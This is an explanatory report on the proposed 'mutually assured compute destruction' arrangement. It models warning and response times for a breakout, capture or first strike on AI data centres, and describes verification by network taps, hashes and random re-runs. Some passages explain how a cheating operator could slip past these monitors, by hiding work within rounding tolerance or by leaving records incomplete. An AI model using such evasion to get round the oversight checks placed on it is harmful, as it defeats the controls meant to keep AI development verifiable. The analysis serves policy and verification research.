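# Warning time in a race to seize AI data centres: could a state notice and destroy the chips first?

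## Why would states race to seize or destroy AI data centres?

Mutually assured compute destruction (MACD) is a proposed arrangement in which the United States and China could each destroy or disable the other's artificial intelligence (AI) chips if the other broke an agreement to slow AI development. The AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, proposed it in July 2026 in a policy scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. Under MACD, a state that wanted to cheat would have to achieve its aim before its rival could notice, decide to act and destroy the chips.

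### AI data centres and the value of a lead

An AI data centre is a building or campus that holds very large numbers of specialised chips, with the power supply and cooling they need. Compute means the chips and the processing they supply. Companies use compute to train AI models and then to run them for customers. Training adjusts a very long list of numbers, the model weights, until the model does its tasks well. Anyone who copies the file of weights has the model, but chips can't be copied that way, so plans to control AI tend to start with the hardware. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says the present route to breakthrough AI depends on amassing compute (CNAS, 2025).

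*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts 2026 spending on compute clusters by America's biggest technology companies at roughly $670 billion, about 2 percent of US GDP. Analysts usually count chips in "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia chip. Chinese companies held roughly 1.16 million of these at the end of 2025, up from about 244,000 at the start of 2024, according to New York Times figures in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. In the Plan A scenario, the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, half of them used for AI research and development. By 2034 it has 60 billion, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026).

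Most of this hardware sits in a few places. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, estimated in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that about 99 percent of the compute useful for AI progress would be in large data centres belonging to big companies. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the largest are the size of small cities and draw whole power plants' worth of electricity. They are hard to hide. They are also slow to replace, because a handful of factories make the chips and a single Dutch company makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need.

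A state might attack AI data centres because their chips could power an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the AI research themselves and progress becomes very fast. Better AI researchers build still better ones, and more chips allow more of them to work at once. At the ordinary pace of progress, a country six months behind has somewhat worse AI, but Kokotajlo argues that during an intelligence explosion the same six months could become an extremely large gap in capability. The leading country could reach superintelligence (AI far better than the best human experts at everything) while its rival still had something like today's systems. The rival would then have reason to fear for its independence. It might also fear that the leader would lose control of its own AI, which Kokotajlo thinks is more likely than not if the present race continues. That risk would give even a country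 with no hope of winning a strong reason to stop the leader.

Many people reject the premise that a short lead in AI would be decisive. thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who finds the whole scenario implausible and does not accept that superintelligence would bring anything close to omnipotence. If Lee is right, a lead of a few months is worth about as much in AI as in other industries, and no government has a good reason to storm or bomb a data centre over it. But a race could still start if just one government believed a short lead would be decisive and another suspected it of acting on that belief.

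### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

An idea from 2025, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), starts from this fear. If one power came close to an AI system that would give it a strategic monopoly, its rivals would have a motive to sabotage the project to protect their own survival. They could do so by means ranging from covert operations that degrade a training run to physical damage that disables the data centre. Every power can foresee this response, so none dares to make a bid for dominance. MAIM's proponents compare it to nuclear mutual assured destruction and think the world is already approaching it without any treaty. They think states should maintain it by telling each other in advance which acts would bring which responses, building AI data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see some of what goes on inside.

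Sabotaging an AI project differs from nuclear retaliation in timing. The threat of nuclear retaliation deters an attacker even if the response comes after the first missiles have landed, because the attacker would still lose its cities. Sabotage has to happen before the AI project succeeds. Once the leader in the race has a superintelligence and has copied its weights somewhere safe, destroying the data centre would punish the leader but no longer stop it.

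MAIM also leaves each state's data centres where they are, mostly on its own territory. Kokotajlo gives the example of Northern Virginia, which has data centres just outside Washington, DC. He says that if China had to fire missiles at them to stop an American project, the exchange could easily grow into a world war. That risk makes the threat hard to believe.

MACD, the newer proposal, keeps MAIM's threat and tries to make it safer to carry out. The two ideas are closely related. One of MAIM's three authors complained under the announcement of Plan A that the scenario did not mention MAIM, which he called the generalisation of MACD, and the AI Futures Project apologised and agreed to add a citation. Under MACD, the states agree to build their data centres within each other's reach, whereas MAIM leaves each state to find its own way to reach the other's.

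### MACD in "AI 2040: Plan A"

The AI Futures Project released Plan A on 9 July 2026 and calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) summed up the plan as a call to slow everything down, because its authors think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. In the scenario, the United States proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. Companies declare their chips, each side sends inspectors to the other's sites, and all new training stops while the two governments work out rules. Training resumes in 2030 under a ban on rapid intelligence explosions. Companies must publish nearly all their AI research, though not their model weights, and superintelligence arrives around 2040 instead of around 2030.

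The arrangement is meant to work without either government having to trust the other. Chips go into licensed data centres, which Alexander calls "whitesites", where the other side's auditors can check what the machines are doing. Alexander says the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. In the scenario's text, as Hamamoto reports it, each side is confident after a year that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI compute.

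The slowdown creates a danger that MACD is meant to address. Plan A restrains research much more than data centre construction, so chips pile up while the deal lasts. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* likens the pile to dry tinder. In Kokotajlo's example, the deal stops the leading projects in 2029, when they are one year away from superintelligence. By 2033 they have far more compute, and if the deal collapses then, they might reach superintelligence in a month. Everyone would be worse off than if there had been no deal. The plan therefore calls for destroying the data centres built after the deal if the deal fails, so that any renewed race starts from roughly where the earlier one stopped.

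A return to the old balance would favour the United States. Each country would keep some chips in cold storage, switched off and out of the rival's reach, in amounts that match its holdings before the deal. According to *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, the United States has 35 percent of the world's active compute in the scenario's 2040 and China has 20 percent. Of the compute in cold storage, the United States has 80 percent and China has 8 percent. If only the cold storage survived, China would go from having a bit more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. A Chinese government that foresaw this might hesitate to set off the destruction, even in response to a real violation.

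Plan A proposes two ways for each state to stop the other from using its chips, and would put both in place. Under the technical method, every new American chip would stop working unless it kept receiving encrypted permissions, called continue messages, from China. Chinese chips would depend in the same way on messages from the United States. Kokotajlo likes that this method avoids bloodshed but expects governments to worry that someone could hack it or hide a flaw in it.

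Kokotajlo calls the second way "the very blunt, dumb approach". The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds its own in Canada, next to the United States. Each owner is least able to defend them there against the other's military. If the deal breaks down, each side can attack the data centres beside it. Few people live near them, no capital city would be attacked, and the attacker does not have to strike the owner's home territory. Kokotajlo hopes that this would make the destruction of compute "an off-ramp from World War III", but he says it could still lead to one. The economic cost would be enormous, and he wants it to be, because governments would be tempted to use a less costly threat in quarrels over tariffs. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, describes the result as a stalemate in which either side can destroy the other's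 compute if it accepts the loss of its own.

Descriptions of MACD differ on who destroys the chips, which matters for timing. In Forethought's account, the rival does. China detects an American violation, destroys the data centres in Mongolia and cuts off the continue messages. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the rival would move to annex the sites and that the people inside would presumably wreck their own chips to keep them out of enemy hands. In the scenario's text, the same happens in Canada. That works if the owner sees the enemy coming and would rather lose the chips than let the enemy have them. An owner days away from superintelligence might prefer to hold the building and keep the machines running for as long as it could.

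The choice of host countries has drawn much criticism. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, although they are sovereign states with their own interests. He adds that vulnerability does not necessarily produce stability. Kyle Corbitt, in a reaction collected by thezvi, cannot imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres, least of all if the pitch is that Canada is a soft target for the United States. thezvi does not think this is an especially hard part of the problem, provided the economics work. Mongolia may also lack the power. A commenter on the announcement, relying on the chatbot Grok, put the capacity of the country's entire grid at about 2 gigawatts, perhaps twice what one large training run used in 2026. The reply was that builders would add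 new power plants along with the data centres.

Kokotajlo does not insist on either country as the host. He expects several countries to volunteer, since a host would gain money and some real leverage, perhaps including part-ownership of the sites. It would also be physically able to destroy them, so the rival and the owner would both have to guess what the host's government would do in a crisis.

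No such agreement exists as of December 2026. American and Chinese inspectors do not visit each other's AI data centres, and no country has built its AI industry close to a rival so that the rival can destroy it. Alexander says the monitoring equipment that the plan relies on would take another one to two years to get ready. The authors do not expect the plan to happen. 80,000 Hours reports that they put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent. Hamamoto reports that five of the authors gave separate estimates ranging from 3 to 15 percent, and that they consider a race at nearly full speed the most likely path, at 25 to 50 percent. They have still kept promoting the idea, and Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

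### Three forms of the race

If a deal of this kind did exist, a state could try to beat it in more than one way. In each case two lengths of time decide the outcome. Warning time runs from the first detectable sign of a grab to the moment when nobody can undo it. Response time is everything the threatened state has to get through after that first sign:

response time = time to notice + time to confirm + time to decide + time to destroy or disable

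The threatened state wins the race if its response time is shorter than the warning time. To be deterred, the other side must also believe this beforehand. Which state plays which role depends on the form of the race.

| Form | What the seizing state does | Who must notice what | Who must destroy what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Uses its own data centres for forbidden AI development | The rival must notice the forbidden work | The rival must destroy or switch off the owner's chips |
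| Capture | Takes over data centres that belong to the other state | The owner must notice the approach of the takeover | The owner must destroy its own chips |
| Disarming first strike | Disables the other state's compute and its means of retaliating | The victim must notice the attack as it starts | The victim must destroy the attacker's chips while it still can |

Plan A and its critics discuss breakout more than any other case. For example, the United States starts an intelligence explosion in its data centres in Mongolia, and China must discover and stop it before it is complete. In the version that worries Forethought, the cheating state hides the work and continually copies the results out of the data centres (exfiltration), so that it keeps some of them even if it loses the chips. It also prepares to defend the sites once the work is discovered.

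Kokotajlo also describes a breakout that happens in full view. A new American president favours AI, alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend) has made real progress, and some companies announce that they now see a safe path to superintelligence and intend to take it. Other governments are unconvinced but not terrified. China notices immediately and spends its whole response time deciding whether to give up its own data centres to stop something that will probably turn out fine. Critics doubt that a government would go through with it. Kokotajlo accepts that in such a case the United States might go ahead on the assumption that other governments would not carry out their threats.

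A covert project is a different kind of cheating, because the state runs it on chips that it never declared. The rival does not know where to aim and cannot stop those chips by withholding continue messages. Plan A relies on such projects being small. It describes a hypothetical one in China with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of one percent of the world total it assumes for the start of 2029, and calculates that this project would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence. The declared data centres hold nearly all the compute, so a race over them could be much quicker.

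Breakout also gets harder to prevent when more than two states can attempt it. Forethought suggests that if Europe caught up, some of its data centres would presumably have to be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could then no longer stop a European breakout alone. It would depend on China to destroy the data centres within China's reach, and China might be colluding with Europe.

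Capture reverses the roles. The state with troops nearby tries to seize the data centres, and the owner has little time to respond. In the scenario, the United States and Canada move to seize the Chinese data centres in Canada, and China destroys the compute before the United States can take it. China and Mongolia could likewise try to seize American sites. A state might also attempt a capture without a breakout happening first. Kokotajlo mentions a war over Taiwan as one way the deal might collapse, and in a war either side might want the other's chips, along with any model weights still on the machines.

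When a rival tries to seize the data centres, the owner has an advantage that the rival lacks in a breakout, because the owner's staff are already beside the chips and don't have to fight their way in. But Plan A puts the data centres within easy reach of the neighbouring power to make the threat of destruction believable, which also means that troops can seize them with little warning. If the owner notices too late, the rival gains, by moving first, a large stock of working chips that were supposed to be destroyed if the deal collapsed.

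A disarming first strike is an attempt to destroy the rival's compute without losing one's own. Kokotajlo assumes that this cannot be done. A government that destroys the other side's data centres would "naturally have to assume" that it will lose its own in return, and this expectation keeps both sides from acting lightly. Nuclear deterrence rests on a similar expectation, which holds, as his interviewer Luisa Rodriguez pointed out, because a country under nuclear attack has enough time to see the missiles coming and launch its own. A state facing a first strike on its compute would also need enough time to recognise the attack and use its forces, or its control over the continue messages, before the attacker disabled them.

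A state could also strike first if its rival discovers its secret breakout. In the strategy Forethought sketches for a cheating state, the last step is to be ready to destroy the rival's data centres as soon as the rival discovers the secret intelligence explosion. The rival would then be under attack while trying to confirm what it had found and decide whether that justified wrecking a large part of the world economy.

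## How much time would a state have before a breakout succeeded?

A threat to destroy a rival's data centres can stop a breakout only if the destruction finishes before the cheating state has got what it wanted from the chips. The condition for success is:

response time < time the breakout needs − time it runs without leaving a sign

The right side is the warning time, which is shorter than the breakout if the cheating state can completely hide the early part of the work.

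The response time covers four steps. Noticing ends when someone on the threatened side sees a sign of forbidden work. Confirming means ruling out innocent explanations, such as a broken sensor or a permitted experiment that looks like a forbidden one. Deciding ends when a government orders the chips destroyed. Destroying ends when enough of the chips have stopped working, which may be some time after the order.

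A breakout becomes decisive when the cheating state's AI is so far ahead that the rival can no longer resist it. It becomes irreversible once the state has copied the model weights and the research behind them to a safe place, because destroying the data centres would no longer remove the gains. This copying could happen well before superintelligence. Forethought worries about a state that loses its data centres midway through an intelligence explosion, but only after getting its weights and algorithms out. That state would start the race to rebuild with a large lead, though the value of the lead depends on how fast anyone can replace the chips. Calculations that count the time until superintelligence therefore give roughly the most time the threatened state could have.

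### From a year to less than a day

Plan A holds back software progress from about 2030 but lets compute grow. A supplement to the scenario has the world's stock growing about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and much more slowly from 2034 to 2040, at somewhere between 1.3-fold and twofold a year. Forethought adds this up to roughly a hundredfold increase by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The speed-up is therefore

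speed-up = 5ⁿ

where n is the number of tenfold increases since 2030. By 2033 there have been two, which makes the explosion 25 times faster. By 2040 there have been four, which makes it 625 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 takes 14.6 days in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

Suppose, for illustration, that the threatened state needs 12 hours to notice the breakout, 24 to confirm it, 36 to decide what to do and 12 to destroy the chips. Its response would take 84 hours, or 3.5 days. In 2033 the state would finish with 11 days to spare, unless the breakout had already run unnoticed for that long. In 2040 the response would take six times as long as the whole explosion. Even if the state decided instantly, the other three steps would take 48 hours, which is still longer than the explosion.

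At these growth rates, the explosion's duration falls to 3.5 days when compute reaches about 770 times its 2030 level, around mid-2034. An arrangement that worked comfortably in 2033 could fail a year or two later even if no one broke the rules.

The destruction also has to be nearly complete. If a tenth of the compute gives a fifth of the speed, a state that lost nine-tenths of its chips with seven hours of work left at full speed would still finish in about 35 hours.

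The 2040 figure is less certain than the 2033 one because it depends on the growth rate in the later years. The explosion would take about a day and a half in 2040 if growth were at the low end of the supplement's range, and about five hours if it were at the high end. The figures also assume the whole world's compute, while a breakout would use one country's share. In the scenario, the United States has 35 percent of active compute in 2040, down from about 80 percent before the deal. Even if it used all its active chips, its explosion would take about 25 hours instead of 14. A 3.5-day response would be too slow in all of these cases.

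In Kokotajlo's example for 2033, a year shrinks to a month, which is longer than Forethought's two weeks, but the inputs are similar. He told 80,000 Hours that the racers might have 10 to 100 times as much compute as they otherwise would, and by the fivefold rule a month corresponds to about 35 times as much. He also said that they would be less than a year away even before counting the progress made during the deal. By the middle of the 2030s, the scenario's AI systems match top human experts, so a cheating state would need to make less progress than in 2029.

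Software can accumulate just as chips can. Plan A lets companies research new algorithms as long as they publish them, and the parties to the deal then decide which are too dangerous to use. Forethought points out that a cheating state could start using all the banned techniques almost at once. It also expects a growing number of companies and countries to have enough compute for a fast intelligence explosion through the 2030s. Each would have a reason to start first if it suspected that another was about to.

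### Serial time and smaller speed-ups

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that more chips speed up everything in AI research. Some steps need serial time, meaning that one must end before the next can begin. If researchers must wait a week for an experiment's results, more chips let them run more experiments during that week but don't shorten the wait. To fit a year of progress into 14 hours, the cheating state would have to get around nearly every such delay on its first attempt.

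Even a very small amount of serial time makes a large difference in 2040. Suppose 1 percent of the original year, a bit less than four days, cannot be sped up, while the rest goes 625 times faster. The explosion then takes 4.2 days, so a 3.5-day response finishes just in time. If 5 percent is serial, the explosion takes 19 days. Beyond a certain point, more compute hardly shortens the explosion, because slow experiments take up almost all the remaining time.

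However, a cheating state could do some of the weeks-long experiments years before the breakout, legally and in public, because Plan A permits research on new algorithms. Very capable AI researchers might also find quicker substitutes for slow experiments, for example by learning to predict the result of a long training run from a short one. Serial time makes a 14-hour explosion look unlikely, but it doesn't guarantee the threatened state several weeks.

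The speed-up from compute may also be smaller than fivefold. Gan (2026) assumes in *Agreements Have a Clock* that quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles the pace of progress. On that assumption, ten times the compute makes research about 3.2 times faster. A one-year explosion then takes 36.5 days in 2033 and 3.65 days in 2040, so the 3.5-day response still succeeds in 2040, but with less than four hours to spare.

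| Assumption | Length in 2033 | Length in 2040 | Is 3.5 days fast enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute, five times the speed | 14.6 days | 14 hours | In 2033 only |
| The same, with 1 percent of the year serial | 18 days | 4.2 days | Yes, barely in 2040 |
| The same, with 5 percent of the year serial | 32 days | 19 days | Yes |
| Ten times the compute, 3.2 times the speed (Gan) | 36.5 days | 3.65 days | Yes, barely in 2040 |
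| Ten times the compute, twice the speed | 91 days | 23 days | Yes |

All of these figures assume that an explosion in 2030 would take one year, and nobody knows whether it would. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives only about a 60 percent chance that software progress would keep accelerating after the initial boost from automating AI research. It estimates that software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient before reaching its limits, and acknowledges a fair amount of guesswork. The AI Futures Project has forecast how long it would take to get from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top human experts. According to Gan, the median forecasts range from 9 to 18 months, but the 90th-percentile forecasts range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. Even 15.5 years would shrink to nine days by 2040 under the fivefold rule.

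A slow baseline also provides limited reassurance. If a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion in 2030, years of building data centres could remove that shortage. Forethought considers this the case in which Plan A could do the most harm, because the deal would have created a new danger.

### Why the time to respond shrinks during a pause

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause in which a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop improving their AI but continue safety research and keep adding chips. The follower then secretly resumes improving its AI. Its catch-up time is how long it takes to match the leader, whose AI has not improved.

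The leader in this model responds by restarting its own development. It does not destroy anything. The restart delay is the time between discovering the secret work and having its own projects running again. As long as the pause has enough time left to run, the leader stays ahead if:

time to detect + restart delay < catch-up time

The follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, twice its original lag. This is because it makes most of its early progress by copying. In the model it closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month with ideas that reach it from the leader, and these account for 81 percent of its progress at first. As the gap narrows there is less left to copy, and the follower has to rely on its own slower research. If that research runs at a constant speed a, the gap is G and copying closes a share δ of the gap each month, then:

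catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

But the follower's own research speeds up as its compute grows. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, a little slower than in Plan A's early years, and that research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating one year into the pause therefore has twice the research capacity of one that starts on the first day, with the same gap to close. Catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. An inspector comparing the two countries' best AI systems would see the same gap throughout. Monitors who take ten months to discover a secret project would be fast enough to catch one that began on the first day of the pause, but not one that began a year later.

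Gan then calculates how long both governments would be willing to pay for enough monitoring. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it breaks out and the rival doesn't respond, and 1.0 in an open race, which follows if a country is caught cheating in time. With these payoffs, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32 percent. As catch-up time falls, keeping the chance at 32 percent takes more monitoring each month, and neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement. At the costs Gan assumes, they reach that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months.

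A 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter a government that calculates as the model assumes, but a government that cheats anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent on the first day of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring, which is over three times the most that either country would pay for. MACD's supporters presumably want a much better chance of detection than 32 percent, so Gan's 18.9 months is a generous estimate for them.

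The date depends heavily on the inputs, and Gan describes the payoffs and costs as illustrative. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement workable through month 31.8, while doubling it makes any agreement impossible. A restart delay of two months makes the date earlier, at month 10.9, as does compute that doubles every three months instead of every six. If the two countries also do the same safety research and verify it, the date moves later, to month 25.5, because compliance is more valuable to both.

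Rivals with similar compute have less time. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind catches up in 4.4 months even at the start of the agreement, and at the baseline cost no agreement holds. This matters for Plan A, which makes companies publish their research and lets China come much closer to the United States in compute. If the two countries are level, a secret project puts the cheating side ahead immediately, and whether the agreement holds depends on how large a lead is decisive. The agreement never holds if a lead equal to six months of full-speed progress is enough, but it lasts until month 12.4 if twelve months' worth is needed.

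The main version of the model makes the strong assumption that the follower wins a decisive strategic advantage once it overtakes the leader's paused AI. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader but still loses the race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Once ahead, it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's pace. The leader restarts on schedule and wins the race in month 39.6. The shrinking catch-up time therefore matters as much as the model implies only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps for a cyberattack or a new weapon.

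The leader could also be the one that cheats, as in Forethought's example of an American breakout. For that case, Gan assumes the follower has 12 months to respond, without deriving the figure. If that time also shrinks as compute grows, and a leader needs 12 months' worth of full-speed progress to win, the follower has seven months to respond to a breakout that starts one year into the pause, and less than four months if it starts two years in.

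These estimates are in months, while Forethought's calculation gives days or hours. Much of the difference comes from the dates and the assumed speed-up. Gan's example covers a three-year pause, and his follower starts with very little research capacity of its own. A secret project might instead have the leader's research capacity and have to cover the model's whole 18-month path from automated coding to AI beyond the top experts. In that case, his equations with Plan A's compute figures give about three months in 2033 and nine or ten days in 2040. Nine or ten days would leave time for a 3.5-day response, but very little time to argue about whether the evidence was good enough.

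### What near-real-time checks would change

Faster detection lets other states respond sooner and makes cheating less attractive. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study AI chips with an added security processor that can prove to outsiders what the chip has been doing. They argue that if such proofs arrive almost in real time, a cheating state would have to complete its decisive move extremely quickly, perhaps within hours, which they did not find particularly plausible in April 2025.

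With the compute of 2025 or 2030, they are probably right. Under the fivefold rule, though, Plan A's compute in 2040 would allow an intelligence explosion in 14 hours, which is the case they set aside. Real-time checks would also remove only the time it takes to notice a breakout. In the 3.5-day example, that saves 12 hours, but confirming the breakout, deciding how to respond and destroying the chips would still take three days.

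Aarne and Petrie have a simpler response in mind, which is for the other side to abandon the agreement and race as well. That takes less time to carry out than a military strike. They give a condition for when an agreement of this kind is stable:

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe in a race) × chance of winning after cheating first < 1

If keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and a race has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, a state should cheat only if going first gives it at least a 74 percent chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, a 56 percent chance is enough. Aarne and Petrie expect rapid detection to keep the chance close to 50 percent, because the rival starts racing almost as soon as the cheater does. A head start of a few hours matters little in a race that lasts a year, but it could decide one that lasts less than a day.

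Aarne and Petrie also see a danger in agreements that only verify what chips are doing, without limiting what they can do. All that compute would be available for forbidden work as soon as the agreement collapsed, and a very fast race could follow. If governments came to believe that a short burst of cheating could be decisive, Aarne and Petrie think chips that refuse to run forbidden work would be safer. But a state that got around the restrictions on its own chips would then have a longer head start, because its rivals would need time to unlock theirs.

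### Limiting hardware and letting software advance

Forethought suggests avoiding the problem by reversing Plan A's priorities, an idea 80,000 Hours attributes to Tom Davidson. Governments would ban new AI data centres and chip factories, and AI would improve slowly through better software. If the deal collapsed, the racers would first have to build their extra data centres, which Kokotajlo agrees would take a lot of time. On the simple calculation, with compute held at its 2030 level, a one-year explosion would still take about a year, and a 3.5-day response would use up 1 percent of that time.

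A looser limit would provide some of the same extra time. If governments capped compute at 30 times its 2030 level, the fivefold rule gives an explosion lasting about 34 days. A commenter under the announcement of *AI 2040* prefers a related plan, in which governments heavily restrict the supply of compute without trying to stop algorithmic progress directly. Algorithms would still advance more slowly, because there would be fewer chips for experiments. The commenter thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures.

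These calculations leave out improvements in software. After several years of better algorithms, a cheating state would start much closer to superintelligence and might need far less than a year to reach it. How much less depends on how far governments could slow software progress, which would be harder to control than the number of chips. A reader replying to Forethought raised this objection, noting that someone might invent a new kind of AI that learns from far fewer examples. A sufficiently efficient algorithm might not need a large data centre. In that case, there would be no obvious target to destroy, and threatening the large sites would not deter anyone.

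Better software also helps secret projects. Chips are hard to smuggle in large numbers, but a small hidden data centre could run any algorithm that leaked. Forethought proposes tightening security, favouring algorithms that work only at large scale, and designing software to run badly on the chips a secret project is likely to have.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would be very happy with a version of Plan A along these lines, but he sees drawbacks for safety. He suspects that much of the risk of misaligned AI comes from changes in how the systems work, and that making the same kind of system larger adds only a little. Extra compute also allows developers to use safer methods that are less efficient. For example, many current AI models write out their reasoning in words that people can read, while a more efficient successor might reason in "neuralese", internal signals that people can't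 read. If readable reasoning needed ten times as much compute, a world that was still building data centres could supply it within a year or two. Without new data centres, the same choice would slow AI down tenfold. There would also be less compute for the rest of the economy.

Forethought is unsure which approach is safer overall but would start with software. If people could not make the new systems safe, governments could still allow more data centres, although building them would take a while. Reversing a build-out of data centres and chip factories would mean demolishing them after they had become enormously valuable, and their owners would resist.

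Kokotajlo also appeals to reversibility but draws the opposite conclusion, because governments can destroy chips but nobody can uninvent an algorithm. This argument depends on governments being willing to destroy the chips. If they are not, the data centres are as permanent as the algorithms, and they make any later intelligence explosion much faster.

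## How soon would monitors notice forbidden work?

Troops approaching a data centre would be visible on satellite images and to the people inside. But a breakout can begin with no outward sign, because the building and the chips stay the same and only the calculations change. The earlier example of a 3.5-day response allowed 12 hours to notice forbidden work. Whether monitors could notice it that quickly depends on what they can measure without trusting the data centre's operator, and on how often they check.

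Monitors who only counted training runs would miss much of the research in an intelligence explosion, because it would consist of inference, which means running a finished model. From outside, an AI designing a forbidden algorithm looks a lot like one answering customers' questions. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats using a permitted model for forbidden work as the hardest violation to catch. Cankaya's design therefore keeps evidence of every use of a model.

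### Taps, records and re-runs

When a permitted model receives a request and sends back an answer, a tap on the network cable copies both. The tap divides the copy into pieces and computes a hash of each one, which is a short code that anyone who has the data can recompute but nobody can turn back into the data. The rival state receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the traffic and a log of what each stretch of it was for. Sending the hashes commits the operator to those records, because any record it substituted later would have a different hash.

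The rival can then pick hashes at random and demand the records behind them. The operator feeds these into a small sealed cluster inside the data centre, which holds at least three sets of machines, one trusted by the operator, one by the rival and one by a third party. Each set checks the records against the hashes, reruns the declared model on the same input and compares the new answer with the recorded one. It also checks whether the model and the use were permitted. The sets must agree before any result leaves the cluster, and the result contains little more than the hashes in question, which protects the operator's secrets.

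Re-running a model on different machines usually gives a slightly different answer, because AI chips round off numbers and the rounding depends on the order in which the chips add them. If inspectors accept approximate matches, a cheating operator can hide information or extra work within the tolerance. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced answers exactly by imitating several types of Nvidia chip in software. The operator doesn't have to slow its models down, but it does have to log details such as how many requests each chip was handling at once. The software is a proof of concept and is not yet efficient.

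The taps and hashes add almost no delay, since they keep up with the traffic. The delay comes from waiting for the next sample, fetching the records, re-running the work and screening it. Governments can choose how often to sample. With one audit a day, forbidden work that started at a random moment would run for an average of 12 hours before the next audit began. That would use up all the time available for noticing in the 3.5-day example, and most of a 14-hour intelligence explosion. With hourly audits, the average wait would be 30 minutes.

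Screening is harder to speed up. A computer can instantly check whether a model is on an approved list, but deciding whether an approved model's research breaks the agreement takes judgement, especially since Plan A permits a lot of AI research. Cankaya suggests giving the job to AI inspectors. The working paper describes a demonstration in which Hausenloy and Li had an AI model use data on a chip's power use, temperature and activity to judge whether the chip was training a model or running one. That is much easier than judging what the model was working on.

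### What random sampling would catch

Inspectors could not re-run everything, but they would not need to. If a share p of the records is illicit and inspectors check n of them at random, then:

chance of at least one hit = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose 1 percent of the records are illicit and inspectors check 300 every hour. The chance of finding at least one illicit record in the first hour is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. This assumes that the records are complete and that a re-run exposes every illicit record it covers. If only 0.1 percent are illicit, the chance is 26 percent in the first hour and reaches 95 percent after ten hours.

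The formula does not contain the total number of records, so 300 checks are as informative about ten billion records as about ten million, and checking takes little computing even for an enormous data centre. Cankaya calculates the computing needed for zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that would let the operator prove an answer is correct without revealing the data behind it. These proofs take far more computing than a plain re-run. For a model with 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers in its weights), one proof takes a single chip about 13 minutes. At that speed, 300 proofs an hour would occupy 67 chips in a fleet of 200,000. For a model a hundred times larger, Cankaya's scaling assumption gives about 670 chips, or a third of 1 percent of the fleet.

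A cheating state could lower its chance of getting caught by using fewer chips, but its breakout would then take longer. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenth of the compute gives a fifth of the speed. The table applies this estimate to the 14-hour explosion of 2040, on the assumptions that monitors make 300 checks an hour and that illicit work takes up the same share of the records as it does of the compute.

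| Illicit share of the work | Time to a 95 percent chance of a hit | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 6 minutes | 2.9 days |
| 1 percent | 1 hour | 14.6 days |
| 0.1 percent | 10 hours | 73 days |
| 0.01 percent | 4.2 days | 1 year |

In every row, the inspectors probably get a hit long before the explosion is over. If confirming the violation, deciding what to do and destroying the chips take another three days, the response finishes in time in every row except the top one, where it is about two hours late. A state that used all its chips would probably set off an alarm within minutes, but it could still win because the threatened state could run out of time for those later steps. Sampling therefore works best against a cautious cheater.

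### Complete records

Sampling can only find work that left a record. If an operator keeps the illicit tenth of its computing out of the records, the illicit share of the recorded work is zero. The formula then gives inspectors a zero chance of finding any of it, whether they check 300 records or 3 million.

Completeness is harder to verify than accuracy. Inspectors can test whether a record is accurate by re-running it. To verify that the records are complete, they would have to show that the chips did nothing else, which no single re-run can do. They would also have to limit how much computing one record may cover, because otherwise a few records could cover a very large amount of work.

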